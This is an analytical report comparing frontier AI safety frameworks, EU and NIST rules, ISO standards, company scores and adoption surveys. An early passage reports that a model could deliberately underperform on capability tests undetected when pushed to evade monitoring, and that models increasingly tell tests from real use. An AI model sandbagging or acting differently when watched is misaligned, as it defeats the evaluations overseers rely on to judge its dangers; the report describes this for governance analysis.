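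The ratings in other categories also depended on judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the model High in biology and chemistry and below High in self-improvement. The model had passed three of the four biological tests for the High level, and OpenAI thought two of those might have become too easy to be useful. In cybersecurity, earlier models that failed one of three tests had stayed below High. There may be good scientific reasons for the difference, but the framework doesn't specify how many tests a model has to pass, so a developer would need to decide that for each risk.

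All of this assumes that the tests measure what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Under OpenAI's framework, the company should respond to such behaviour by finding a testing method that overcomes it or by assuming a conservative upper limit on the model's ability, though someone still has to choose that limit.

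Most of the framework that OpenAI is rewriting dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Thresholds written years ahead will probably need revision just when they start to matter, so a developer would benefit from scheduling a review before its models approach them.

### The EU Code's Safety and Security chapter

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a chapter for developers of the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. This threshold determines which developers have the extra duties, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model may be.

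The chapter contains ten commitments. A developer that signs must write a safety and security framework, identify the serious risks its model could pose, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them through safeguards and security. The remaining commitments cover reports to the EU's AI Office, responsibility within the company, serious incidents, and record-keeping. Every developer that signs must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

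The code requires the developer to define its own levels of cyber skill, or "tiers", based on what a model can do, and does not itself define which level is dangerous. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie above the model's current abilities, and the developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer has a cyber tier above Astra's level, because Critical is the top of its scale. OpenAI covers the code in its Frontier Governance Framework instead, but a developer relying on a similar two-level scale would need to add a third level.

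The code is much stricter about procedure than OpenAI's framework. A developer normally has to give the AI Office a report on a model by the time it releases the model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the theft of its weights, within five days of learning of it, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for reporting incidents to an authority.

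The code and OpenAI differ in a similar way on outside testing. Under the code, a developer must use independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI promises outside tests of capabilities only if it judges them warranted, and only "when available and feasible".

Both texts let the developer decide whether to proceed. The code forbids proceeding if the risks are unacceptable by the developer's own criteria, and lists possible responses, such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards. The AI Office can question those criteria, which gives the developer a reason to set them carefully, but it does not supply replacements.

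### What NIST and ISO offer a frontier developer

NIST leaves even more for the company to decide. Its AI Risk Management Framework explicitly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. It advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks, but leaves them to decide which risks are unacceptable. The companion document on generative AI lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk, but does not set the level of ability at which a developer should act.

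NIST's closest match to a frontier safety framework is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of voluntary guidelines whose second draft appeared in January 2025. It covers forecasting misuse, protecting the weights, testing the model and monitoring it after release. NIST wants developers to decide in advance how much misuse risk they would accept. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, so developers can use the draft as a list of tasks but not as settled policy.

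ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to the organisation. It contributes to the release decision by requiring a certified developer to assign responsibilities, carry out internal audits at planned intervals, and have senior managers review the results.

| Text | Who sets the danger threshold | What happens when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI supplies it, in words | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt until standards exist |
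| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | The developer, in measurable tiers | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation | Stop safely if the risk is unacceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | Treat the risk and record the decision |

Of these four frameworks, only OpenAI's sets a threshold for a dangerous capability. A new developer would probably have to borrow thresholds from another company and deadlines from the EU code. ISO/IEC 42001 could provide the internal audits.

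### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

A developer that plans to borrow from its rivals' frameworks can check them against a study from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks published by twelve companies that had promised them at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Six other companies, including the French developer Mistral AI, had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

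The study has 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four dimensions that count equally. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion and gave quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored the fourth, risk governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and the Emirati company G42 with 24. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

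| Dimension | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them, and what the public learns. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy these arrangements from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI do not exist yet. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive responsible for risk, but the median was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Appointing a risk officer requires no new science, so low scores here are harder to excuse than low scores for analysis. Some of the low scores may reflect missing paperwork. A large company may well have internal auditors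 already, and could score zero only because its framework gives them no part in AI risk.

The combined score shows that each practice was feasible for at least one company, though it doesn't show that a single company could easily adopt them all. A developer also can't fill every gap by copying a rival's framework. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none scored above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

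### Discretionary wording and weakened commitments

Most of the companies reserved discretion over important steps, including pauses in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". The frameworks often left unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Several companies also measured their risk against that of competitors, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in the clauses described earlier. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

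This finding comes partly from their scoring, which gives "we may" fewer points than "we will". That seems reasonable for a document people read to predict what a company will do. The researchers accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, and on some criteria they gave credit for outside audits in place of firm public promises. But firm verbs don't remove all discretion. "Halt further development" is about as firm as a commitment can be, yet OpenAI's conduct in August still left room to argue about what that commitment required.

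The researchers also found commitments that had weakened without clear justification. The draft framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have removed the thresholds because of Grok 4 or because it decided they were badly designed, but an outsider cannot tell without a change log and reasons.

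### How much weight the scores can bear

The study scores companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a score can overstate or understate what a company does. The study notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public report on a model and its tests), despite a promise in its framework to share evaluation results. OpenAI's new rules on isolation and monitoring, on the other hand, would not raise its score, because it announced them in blog posts and the study counted only frameworks. The scores also don't measure whether a commitment is any good, so a company could earn points for a clear threshold that it had set far too high.

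SaferAI also supplied the scoring criteria. They come from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which adapted risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Campos co-wrote the new study too. The researchers call the benchmark aspirational. A company would lose points for not setting a numerical risk tolerance for an unfamiliar danger, even if it could defend its view that such a number would be falsely precise. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's.

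Small differences in the ranking mean little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, changing a company's score on one of them from 25 to 50 per cent would change its total by about 0.4 points, so three disagreements of that size could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Differences between rankings can be much larger. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent, while the website AI Lab Watch gave it 5 per cent, though both gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch considers the companies' safety practices more broadly, so both results could be right about what they measure.

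Several scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company has since rewritten. OpenAI's 33 per cent probably still applies to its published framework, since version 2 appears to be the latest.

A developer also can't use the scores to choose between a company's framework and a public one. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU code, but they leave a detailed comparison to future work and do not score the code, NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. GovTech rated texts from a company and from governments side by side, but only on their advice about AI agents. A developer drafting its own framework will probably find the appendix the most useful part of SaferAI's study, because it shows, for each criterion, what each of the twelve companies promised and what the researchers thought was missing.

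## Which people and harms the frameworks cover

SaferAI scored companies on how they plan to manage the mostly catastrophic dangers their frameworks address. A company might therefore get a perfect score without promising anything to a job applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejects.

### Naming, consultation and remedy

A framework can cover an affected party (anyone who bears the consequences of an AI system, whether or not they use it) in three ways. It can name the harm, such as discrimination in hiring. It can require an organisation to consult the people at risk before it decides anything. It can give them a remedy, such as an appeal, a correction or compensation. Naming a harm is easiest for the author, but a framework that names discrimination may still leave an employer free to ignore it.

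These forms of coverage matter in different ways to five groups:

- Workers may find that an AI system selects them for a job, monitors them, sets their tasks or replaces them.
- People subject to automated decisions include applicants for loans, insurance and welfare benefits.
- Bystanders can suffer from a system that they never chose to use, like a woman whose photograph someone turns into fake pornography.
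- Speakers of less-served languages may get worse answers and weaker safety filters, because developers have less data and run fewer tests in Hausa, say, than in English.
- Residents near data centres may have to live with noise, higher electricity bills and pressure on the water supply.

### What OpenAI's framework "allows" and "demands"

Coggins and colleagues wanted to separate what a safety policy mentions from what it makes people do. They used affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes possible, for whom and in what circumstances. A football makes a game possible, for example, but only if somebody finds it, can play, and lives among people who also want to play. The researchers treated version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an object of this kind and sorted its passages by how strongly they push someone towards an action:

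- **Allows:** the framework leaves the action open. OpenAI may test a model for unfair discrimination, but nothing in the framework asks it to.
- **Encourages:** the framework makes the action easier or more attractive.
- **Requests:** the framework asks for the action, but someone can still avoid it. The tests for cyberattack skills are an example.
- **Demands:** nobody can work around the requirement.

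The scale also has terms for discouraging an action and for refusing it, such as a veto by the Safety Advisory Group.

The researchers then compared OpenAI's priorities with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects more than 1,600 risks from the literature and sorts them into 24 categories. The three capabilities OpenAI tracks fall into three of these categories. Biological and chemical weapons share a category with cyberattacks, while AI self-improvement belongs partly to "dangerous capabilities" and partly to "governance failure". The researchers count the other 21 categories as deprioritised. In its framework, OpenAI requests some research on three of those, including AI that pursues its own goals, and merely allows evaluation of the remaining 18. These 18 include privacy, unequal performance across groups, declining job quality and environmental harm, and therefore most of the harms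 to the five groups.

The count of 21 needs some care because it gives very unequal categories the same weight. "AI welfare and rights" counts as much as the category that contains cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI chose its risks for their severity, and a plan to prevent thousands of deaths would naturally leave out most of a general list of risks. Bystanders are arguably the plan's main beneficiaries, since most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have used the model that helped cause it. But the framework gives bystanders no say in how much risk OpenAI accepts.

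The study also finds that the framework demands no evaluation of any risk, a result that depends more on the kind of document it is than on OpenAI's wording. Coggins and colleagues point out that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and that leadership can bypass the evaluations. By that reasoning no voluntary policy could demand anything, so the top of the scale can't distinguish a strict company policy from a lax one. That part of the scale would be more useful for comparing a policy with a law, and the researchers suggest applying the method to the EU AI Act. They examined one framework and three decision-makers inside OpenAI, so they didn't assess what the framework offers people outside the company.

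### Do OpenAI's other policies fill the gaps?

OpenAI can reply that the Preparedness Framework is only one part of what it calls its "safety stack", and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge this. They note that OpenAI also tested its o3 and o4-mini models for hallucinations, bias, fairness and the ability to identify people, among other things. They answer that the framework offers no guidelines on safeguards for the risks it leaves out, but OpenAI's other documents may supply them.

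OpenAI's usage policies go furthest. The October 2025 version forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in employment, housing, credit, insurance, education and several other areas. It also bans most attempts to infer people's emotions at work or school, and restricts the use of a person's likeness without their consent. These rules address harms to workers, applicants and bystanders, but OpenAI enforces them against its customers, chiefly by cutting off their access. A rejected applicant could report the employer if she managed to learn that it used OpenAI's model, but she isn't a party to the contract and can't use the contract to get the decision reviewed.

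The Model Spec tells OpenAI's models to protect privacy and to avoid helping users harm others. It ranks whose instructions a model should follow, with OpenAI first, then the businesses that build on the model, then users. The ranking leaves out bystanders. This is sensible, because anyone could hijack a model that obeyed every person mentioned in an email, but bystanders who want to object have to do so elsewhere. In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a survey of about 1,000 people on the Model Spec and changed some of the text in response. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on, and the survey gave affected groups no right to be consulted in future.

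System cards, the reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, help readers judge how well a model works in their language. The 2024 card for GPT-4o included tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. A hospital in northern Nigeria could use such results to decide whether a model was good enough for its patients. However, the card set no minimum score for release.

None of these documents covers people who live near data centres. OpenAI promised separately in January 2026 that its Stargate data centres would not raise local electricity prices and that each site would have a plan based on local views. Residents probably have firmer rights under planning law than this promise of consultation gives them.

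OpenAI's reply is therefore a good answer to the charge that it ignores most harms. It is much weaker on whether outsiders have standing, because they can rarely use any of these documents to make OpenAI or its customers act.

### NIST's harms to people, organisations and ecosystems

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers a much wider range of harms than OpenAI's, in three categories. Harm to people includes damage to a person's rights, safety or economic opportunities, discrimination against part of the population, and damage to democratic participation or access to education. Harm to an organisation includes security breaches, financial losses and a damaged reputation. Harm to an ecosystem includes damage to the financial system, supply chains or the natural environment. All five groups of people fit into this scheme, including the residents near a data centre.

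NIST doesn't rank the three kinds of harm, so a company could follow the framework while giving most of its attention to its own reputation and recording that it had considered everybody else. The framework also calls for policies to collect and use feedback from outside the team that built or deployed the system, and for the appeals process described earlier. It therefore includes all three forms of coverage, but it is voluntary, so a company can adopt the list of harms without the appeals process.

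### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that use AI to assess creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to set prices or assess risk for life and health cover. A supermarket that uses AI to screen job applicants normally has no duty under Article 27, even though the Act classes recruitment as high-risk.

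The deployer has to describe:

1. how it will use the system;
2. for how long and how often;
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific harms those groups could suffer;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including its arrangements for complaints.

The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, but banks and insurers do not have to, so a loan applicant may never see the assessment of the risks to people like her.

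The assessment in Article 27 requires a deployer to identify who might be harmed and how. The article doesn't require the deployer to consult affected groups, though the Act's preamble suggests involving their representatives where appropriate. The deployer must also describe its complaints process, but the article doesn't set a deadline for replies or require the deployer to reverse a bad decision.

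The EU amended Article 27 in July 2026, before anyone had to comply with it. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a deployer carrying out a fundamental rights impact assessment may refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment it has already done for the same system. The AI Office will also produce a questionnaire template. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, was relieved in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the fundamental rights assessment had survived pressure to weaken or remove it, but worried that the cross-references could narrow it to data protection. This worry is reasonable because a benefits system can handle personal data properly and still treat disabled claimants unfairly. The change could also help slightly with consultation, since EU data protection law tells organisations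 to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate" and Article 27 has no such instruction.

Another part of the Omnibus allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it "does not create any obligation" to do so. This gives deployers a legal basis for checking whether their systems disadvantage an ethnic minority, without giving that minority a right to have the check done.

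### Which duties apply now

The Omnibus also postponed most of the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 27. In November 2026 the position is as follows:

| Rule | Whom it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Right to human review of fully automated decisions, under EU data protection law | People subject to the decision | In force since 2018 |
| Right to complain to an authority about a breach of the AI Act | Anyone | Applies since August 2026 |
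| Ban on AI-generated intimate images of real people without consent | The people depicted | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| Article 27 assessment | People whom the high-risk system affects | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Employers' duty to inform workers about high-risk systems | Workers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and monitoring |
| NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42005 | All groups, in principle | Available, voluntary |

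The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, though not the right itself, so the right will probably have little practical effect until December 2027.

If a system was already on the market or in use before the new date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. A bank that began using a credit-scoring system in early 2027 could apparently keep it for years without an Article 27 assessment, provided nobody redesigned it. Systems intended for public authorities are not exempt, but their suppliers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A benefits claimant could therefore wait almost four more years for protection from a system that is already in use.

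The ban on intimate images takes effect much sooner and is stricter. It covers AI products intended to make such images, products that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards, and deployers who use a system to make them. A bystander does not have to rely on a company's own risk assessment, but would still need national law to obtain compensation.

### ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment

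ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025 to guide organisations through an AI impact assessment. ISO (2025) says it is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so the supermarket that Article 27 does not cover could follow it. The guidance covers effects on individuals, groups and society, and recommends repeating the assessment from design to monitoring after release.

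The final draft by ISO/IEC (2025) has separate headings for people whom the system affects directly and for other interested parties. It covers benefits, harms, failures and foreseeable misuse. Another heading covers the places and languages in which the organisation will use the system, which is rare in these texts. A deployer that completes this part accurately would find out whether its customers speak a language in which it never tested the product. The annexes include a sample template and advice on aligning the assessment with other assessments, which could save work for a bank that also has to comply with Article 27.

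ISO/IEC 42005 is voluntary guidance. Organisations certified under ISO/IEC 42001 must assess how their AI systems affect people, but even they can use another method. An outsider comparing a company's assessment with the guidance would have to persuade the company to share the assessment, and would also have to buy the 39-page guidance from ISO for 181 Swiss francs.

### The five groups compared

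| Group | Where a text names the harm | Consultation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | AI Act, NIST, OpenAI's usage policies | AI Act: a duty to inform | Mostly employment law |
| People subject to automated decisions | Article 27, NIST, OpenAI's usage policies | Suggested in the AI Act's preamble | Human review under data protection law |
| Bystanders | OpenAI's framework for mass casualties; the EU ban on intimate images | No specific duty | Complaint to an authority; national law |
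| Speakers of less-served languages | ISO/IEC 42005, system cards | No specific duty | Discrimination law, in some cases |
| Residents near data centres | NIST, under ecosystems | OpenAI's promise; planning law | Planning and environmental law |

People subject to automated decisions have the best coverage, but their strongest right comes from a data protection law older than any of these frameworks. That right applies only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so an organisation may be able to avoid it by having an employee take a real part in each decision.

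The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk AI system at work, but it does not require employers to consult them. National law sometimes gives workers stronger rights. In Germany, for example, works councils elected by employees have a say in whether and how employers introduce technology that can monitor staff. A multinational that followed only the AI frameworks could overlook these rights.

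The frameworks do least for people who speak languages that AI systems serve poorly. A poor answer in Yoruba may harm someone who has no formal decision to appeal, and discrimination law does not always protect language. AI frameworks also offer little to residents near data centres. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' energy consumption, but they give this information only to regulators who request it, not to the public. Residents who want to stop a noisy cooling system would do better to go to the local planning authority.

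### Counting topics in older ethics documents

Company and public texts differed before today's frameworks existed. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) covers 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Most were ethics principles, guidelines and policy strategies. The study mostly excluded laws and industry standards, so its results don't show how the AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 compares with a company's policy.

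Two researchers read each document and scored 25 topics, such as privacy, unemployment and bias. They gave a topic 0 if it was absent, 1 if the document mentioned it in passing, and 2 if the discussion was substantive. Breadth was the number of topics present, and depth was the average score across all 25.

| | Public bodies | NGOs | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average breadth (out of 25) | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
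| Average depth (0 to 2) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

Company documents covered fewer topics and favoured problems with an apparent technical solution, such as bias and transparency. Public bodies gave more attention to unemployment and economic growth, and NGOs put more emphasis than companies on accountability and misinformation. Cultural sensitivity and existential threats were among the least discussed topics overall, although existential threats now dominate frontier safety frameworks.

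The depth scores exaggerate the gap because a missing topic counts as zero, which lowers the score of any document that covers fewer topics. Schiff and colleagues recalculated depth using only the topics each document covered, and all three sectors scored between about 1.5 and 1.63. Companies covered fewer topics but treated each about as fully as the other sectors did. Their documents were also much shorter, which may explain some of the difference in breadth.

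On consultation, the study found that about three-quarters of the public bodies' documents came from a process that was at least partly open, and about half from a highly participatory one. About three-quarters of the company documents came from a closed process. The researchers relied on the documents for information about how they were drafted, so they may have missed some consultation. Documents drafted in a closed process tended to have narrower coverage, but the researchers could not show that one caused the other.

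A text can get a high depth score without requiring anything. A single clear sentence in a one-page code could earn a 2, the highest score, so a company could get a 2 on unemployment by declaring that it cares about workers.

Nobody appears to have repeated the sector comparison on newer documents, though later researchers have used related methods on public texts. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) separately records whether a document includes a principle, how deeply it discusses that principle, and whether it provides concrete ways to implement it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) also measures breadth and depth separately, but only for US federal documents.

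*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) shows that breadth alone can be misleading. Its researchers coded six international texts by hand and found 75 distinct concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The EU AI Act contained 59 concepts and a 2019 G20 ministerial statement contained 45, about three-quarters as many. But the G20 statement places no binding duty on any company and gives an injured person nowhere to complain.

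## Which frameworks organisations use, and whether use changes conduct

"Use" of a framework can mean that a manager has heard of it, that the company claims to follow it, that an auditor has certified the company, or that somebody made a different decision because of it. Most published figures measure awareness or public claims, which are easier to count than changed decisions.

### The AI Index survey

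Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked organisations what had influenced their decisions on responsible AI. The most common answer was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

| Influence | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| GDPR | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 36% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 21% |
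| OECD AI Principles | 16% |
| None of these, or no change | 12% |
| Other | 4% |

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. Such people are more likely than most managers to know what ISO/IEC 42001 is, and companies that employ them probably take governance more seriously than those that don't. The survey therefore probably overstates how many businesses in general use these frameworks. It also had no responses from China. Even a random sample of 500 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the three-point gap between ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework means little.

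The chart's title refers to organisations "influenced by AI regulations in responsible AI decision-making", but the chart doesn't include the survey question. "Influenced" could apply to a bank that rebuilt its approval process around NIST's four functions or to one where a lawyer had read them briefly. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework were new answers in this round, so the survey can't show whether their influence is growing.

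The chart can't show that lab-authored frameworks go unused, because none of its answers is a lab-authored framework. A company that had copied part of Anthropic's policy could have chosen "Other", but was unlikely to think of doing so when the question was about regulation. A survey across industries would also include few frontier developers, the companies most likely to use such a framework.

### What 2,972 companies disclose

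*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, relies mainly on documents that companies publish, such as annual reports, web pages on AI and privacy policies. The researchers chose 2,972 companies, favouring large ones and those in industries where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights.

A language model then read the documents and filled in a questionnaire for each company. Its instructions were to record an answer only where the text stated it explicitly, and to put anything that needed interpretation in a separate field. Analysts checked at least 10 per cent of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their own entries. The description of the method doesn't include an error rate for the model, so it is hard to know how often it missed relevant sentences in long annual reports.

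Only 13 per cent of the companies, or about 386, said they aligned with a formal AI governance framework. Of those:

- 53 per cent cited the EU AI Act (about 205 companies).
- 12 per cent cited NIST's framework (about 46).
- 10 per cent cited ISO/IEC standards on AI (about 39).
- 43.6 per cent cited something classed as "Other" (about 168).

Many of the companies in the last group referred to internal or non-standard approaches. A company that cited OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework would presumably be in that group too, but the published figures don't break it down further. About three-quarters of the companies that cited any framework cited only one.

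In one place, the report gives the share of companies that follow a framework as 28.7 per cent instead of 13 per cent. The 13 per cent figure fits the rest of the data better, because only communication services has a share above 28.7 per cent and most industries are below 15 per cent. Energy companies had the lowest share, at 2.9 per cent.

### Why the two sources disagree

The gap is enormous when both sets of figures use all organisations as the base.

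| Framework | Report its influence (AI Index survey) | Publicly claim alignment (2,972 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 43% | About 7% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 36% | About 1%, for any ISO/IEC standard on AI |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 33% | About 2% |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A company can use NIST's framework every week without saying so publicly, and it may prefer not to because customers and regulators could hold a public claim against it. Such a company would be counted in the survey but not in the dataset. The samples also differ. Asian companies make up 43 per cent of the dataset, and companies could be included without having an AI governance expert who would answer a questionnaire.

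The dataset probably gives a rough minimum for use, and the survey a rough maximum. A public claim doesn't prove use either, because a company can cite the AI Act on its website and do nothing else about it.

Companies cite the AI Act more often than any other framework, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude from this that companies are much more likely to follow a framework when the law requires it. That is plausible. Nearly half of the companies citing the Act operate outside the EU, but the Act can cover a foreign company that sells there, so citing it may show only that the company knows it has a legal duty. Companies that cite ISO/IEC 42001 have more often done so by choice, though sometimes for legal protection. UNESCO also has an interest in the subject, since the questionnaire is based on its own recommendation on AI ethics.

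### Surveys from organisations that sell governance

IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, sells training and certification in both. Its survey of more than 670 people, published with the software company Credo AI in 2025, found that 77 per cent of organisations were working on AI governance. This is a weaker measure than either of the others, because an organisation that had held only one meeting about governance could be counted as working on it. The respondents probably also include many people whose job is governance.

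In *Can AI governance catch up to innovation*, IAPP writes that AI-specific governance roles expanded by 17 per cent in a year, citing the AI Index. Stanford HAI's summary makes the same claim, but its chart shows that the share of organisations giving such roles primary responsibility for AI governance rose from 14 to 17 per cent. That is evidence that companies are reorganising, but it doesn't show how many people they hired. Information security teams still held primary responsibility most often, at 21 per cent of organisations.

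Schellman, which audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and OneTrust, which sells compliance software, have a more direct interest, because a finding that most companies feel unprepared for AI rules gives companies a reason to buy an audit or a subscription. Such a survey may still be accurate, but readers should check who answered it and how the questions were worded before repeating the percentages. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, though its partnership with a university gives outsiders fuller results to examine.

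### Counting certificates

If 36 per cent of about 500 organisations reported being influenced by ISO/IEC 42001, that is roughly 180 organisations. They do not necessarily all hold a certificate, because a company can use the standard's list of controls without paying an auditor, and many probably do.

A certificate is better evidence than a survey answer because someone from outside has examined the organisation. Certificates are difficult to compare, though, because their scopes differ. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate that covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. A start-up's certificate might cover its only product. Each would add one to a count of certificates, although Amazon's doesn't cover the many other ways the company uses AI. A customer should therefore ask for the scope statement and check that it includes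 the product they intend to buy.

Developers seek certificates too. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system.

### How lab guidance spreads without a citation

The engineers who build the retailer's refund agent may never open a governance framework, but they will read the documentation for the model. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, for example, records each run by default, so a retailer that leaves the setting alone keeps a basic log of its agent's actions without anyone there deciding to follow OpenAI's advice on record-keeping. Usage terms can have a similar effect. OpenAI's customers have to accept its ban on automating high-stakes decisions without human review, and a company might copy the rule into its own procedures without thinking of it as a framework. Neither company would mention an AI lab in a survey about regulation.

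The Model Context Protocol is a shared format for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools, so that developers don't have to write a new connection for every model. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google had both announced support by April 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The protocol is no longer purely lab-authored if authorship is judged by who can change the wording, though AI companies still have a large part in it.

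The protocol's specification includes advice that would fit in a governance framework. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a model's attempt to use a tool, and it directs applications to obtain the user's consent first. Developers can label a tool as read-only or as potentially destructive. The default is to treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive, which is sensible because engineers may forget to add a label.

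The protocol can't enforce the safety recommendations. A retailer could connect its refund tool correctly and still let the agent pay every claim without approval. Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public servers for the protocol in late 2025, but that is a count of connections to data and tools. The number of applications that followed the recommendations could be much smaller.

Organisations that adopt a popular protocol can also inherit its omissions. The first version had no standard method for a server to check whether a client was authorised to connect over the internet, so early adopters had to devise their own or go without until the maintainers added one in March 2025.

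People also change defaults as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people used its coding agent, which asks for approval before many actions. New users let it proceed without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to supervising the agent as it worked. Anthropic was studying its own product, and coding is unusual because a programmer can often undo a mistake, so the retailer shouldn't assume that its staff could supervise refunds the same way.

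### From written policy to daily practice

The 2,972 companies disclose much more about strategy than about practice.

| Disclosure | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| Data protection impact assessments for AI | 18% |
| A policy ensuring that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Human rights impact assessments | 7% |
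| A register of the company's AI models | 2.7% |

The 7 per cent amounts to about 208 companies. Some of the drop from the top of the table to the bottom must reflect what companies like to publicise, because investors expect to read about the board but few ask for a register of models. But the gap also appears among companies that disclose practical work. Of the 836 that reported some kind of impact assessment, only 28.7 per cent also reported a policy on human oversight. The others had identified possible harms but had not told the public who would step in if one occurred.

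The AI Index survey found a similar gap, and its respondents were describing their own organisations in private. Of these, 74 per cent were worried about inaccuracy and 71 per cent were taking steps against it. The figures were 44 and 29 per cent for unintended actions by AI systems, the main danger with agents, and 30 and 22 per cent for equity and fairness. Companies appear to act most readily on risks that would damage their own work, which is a reason to doubt that adopting frameworks will do much for affected parties by itself.

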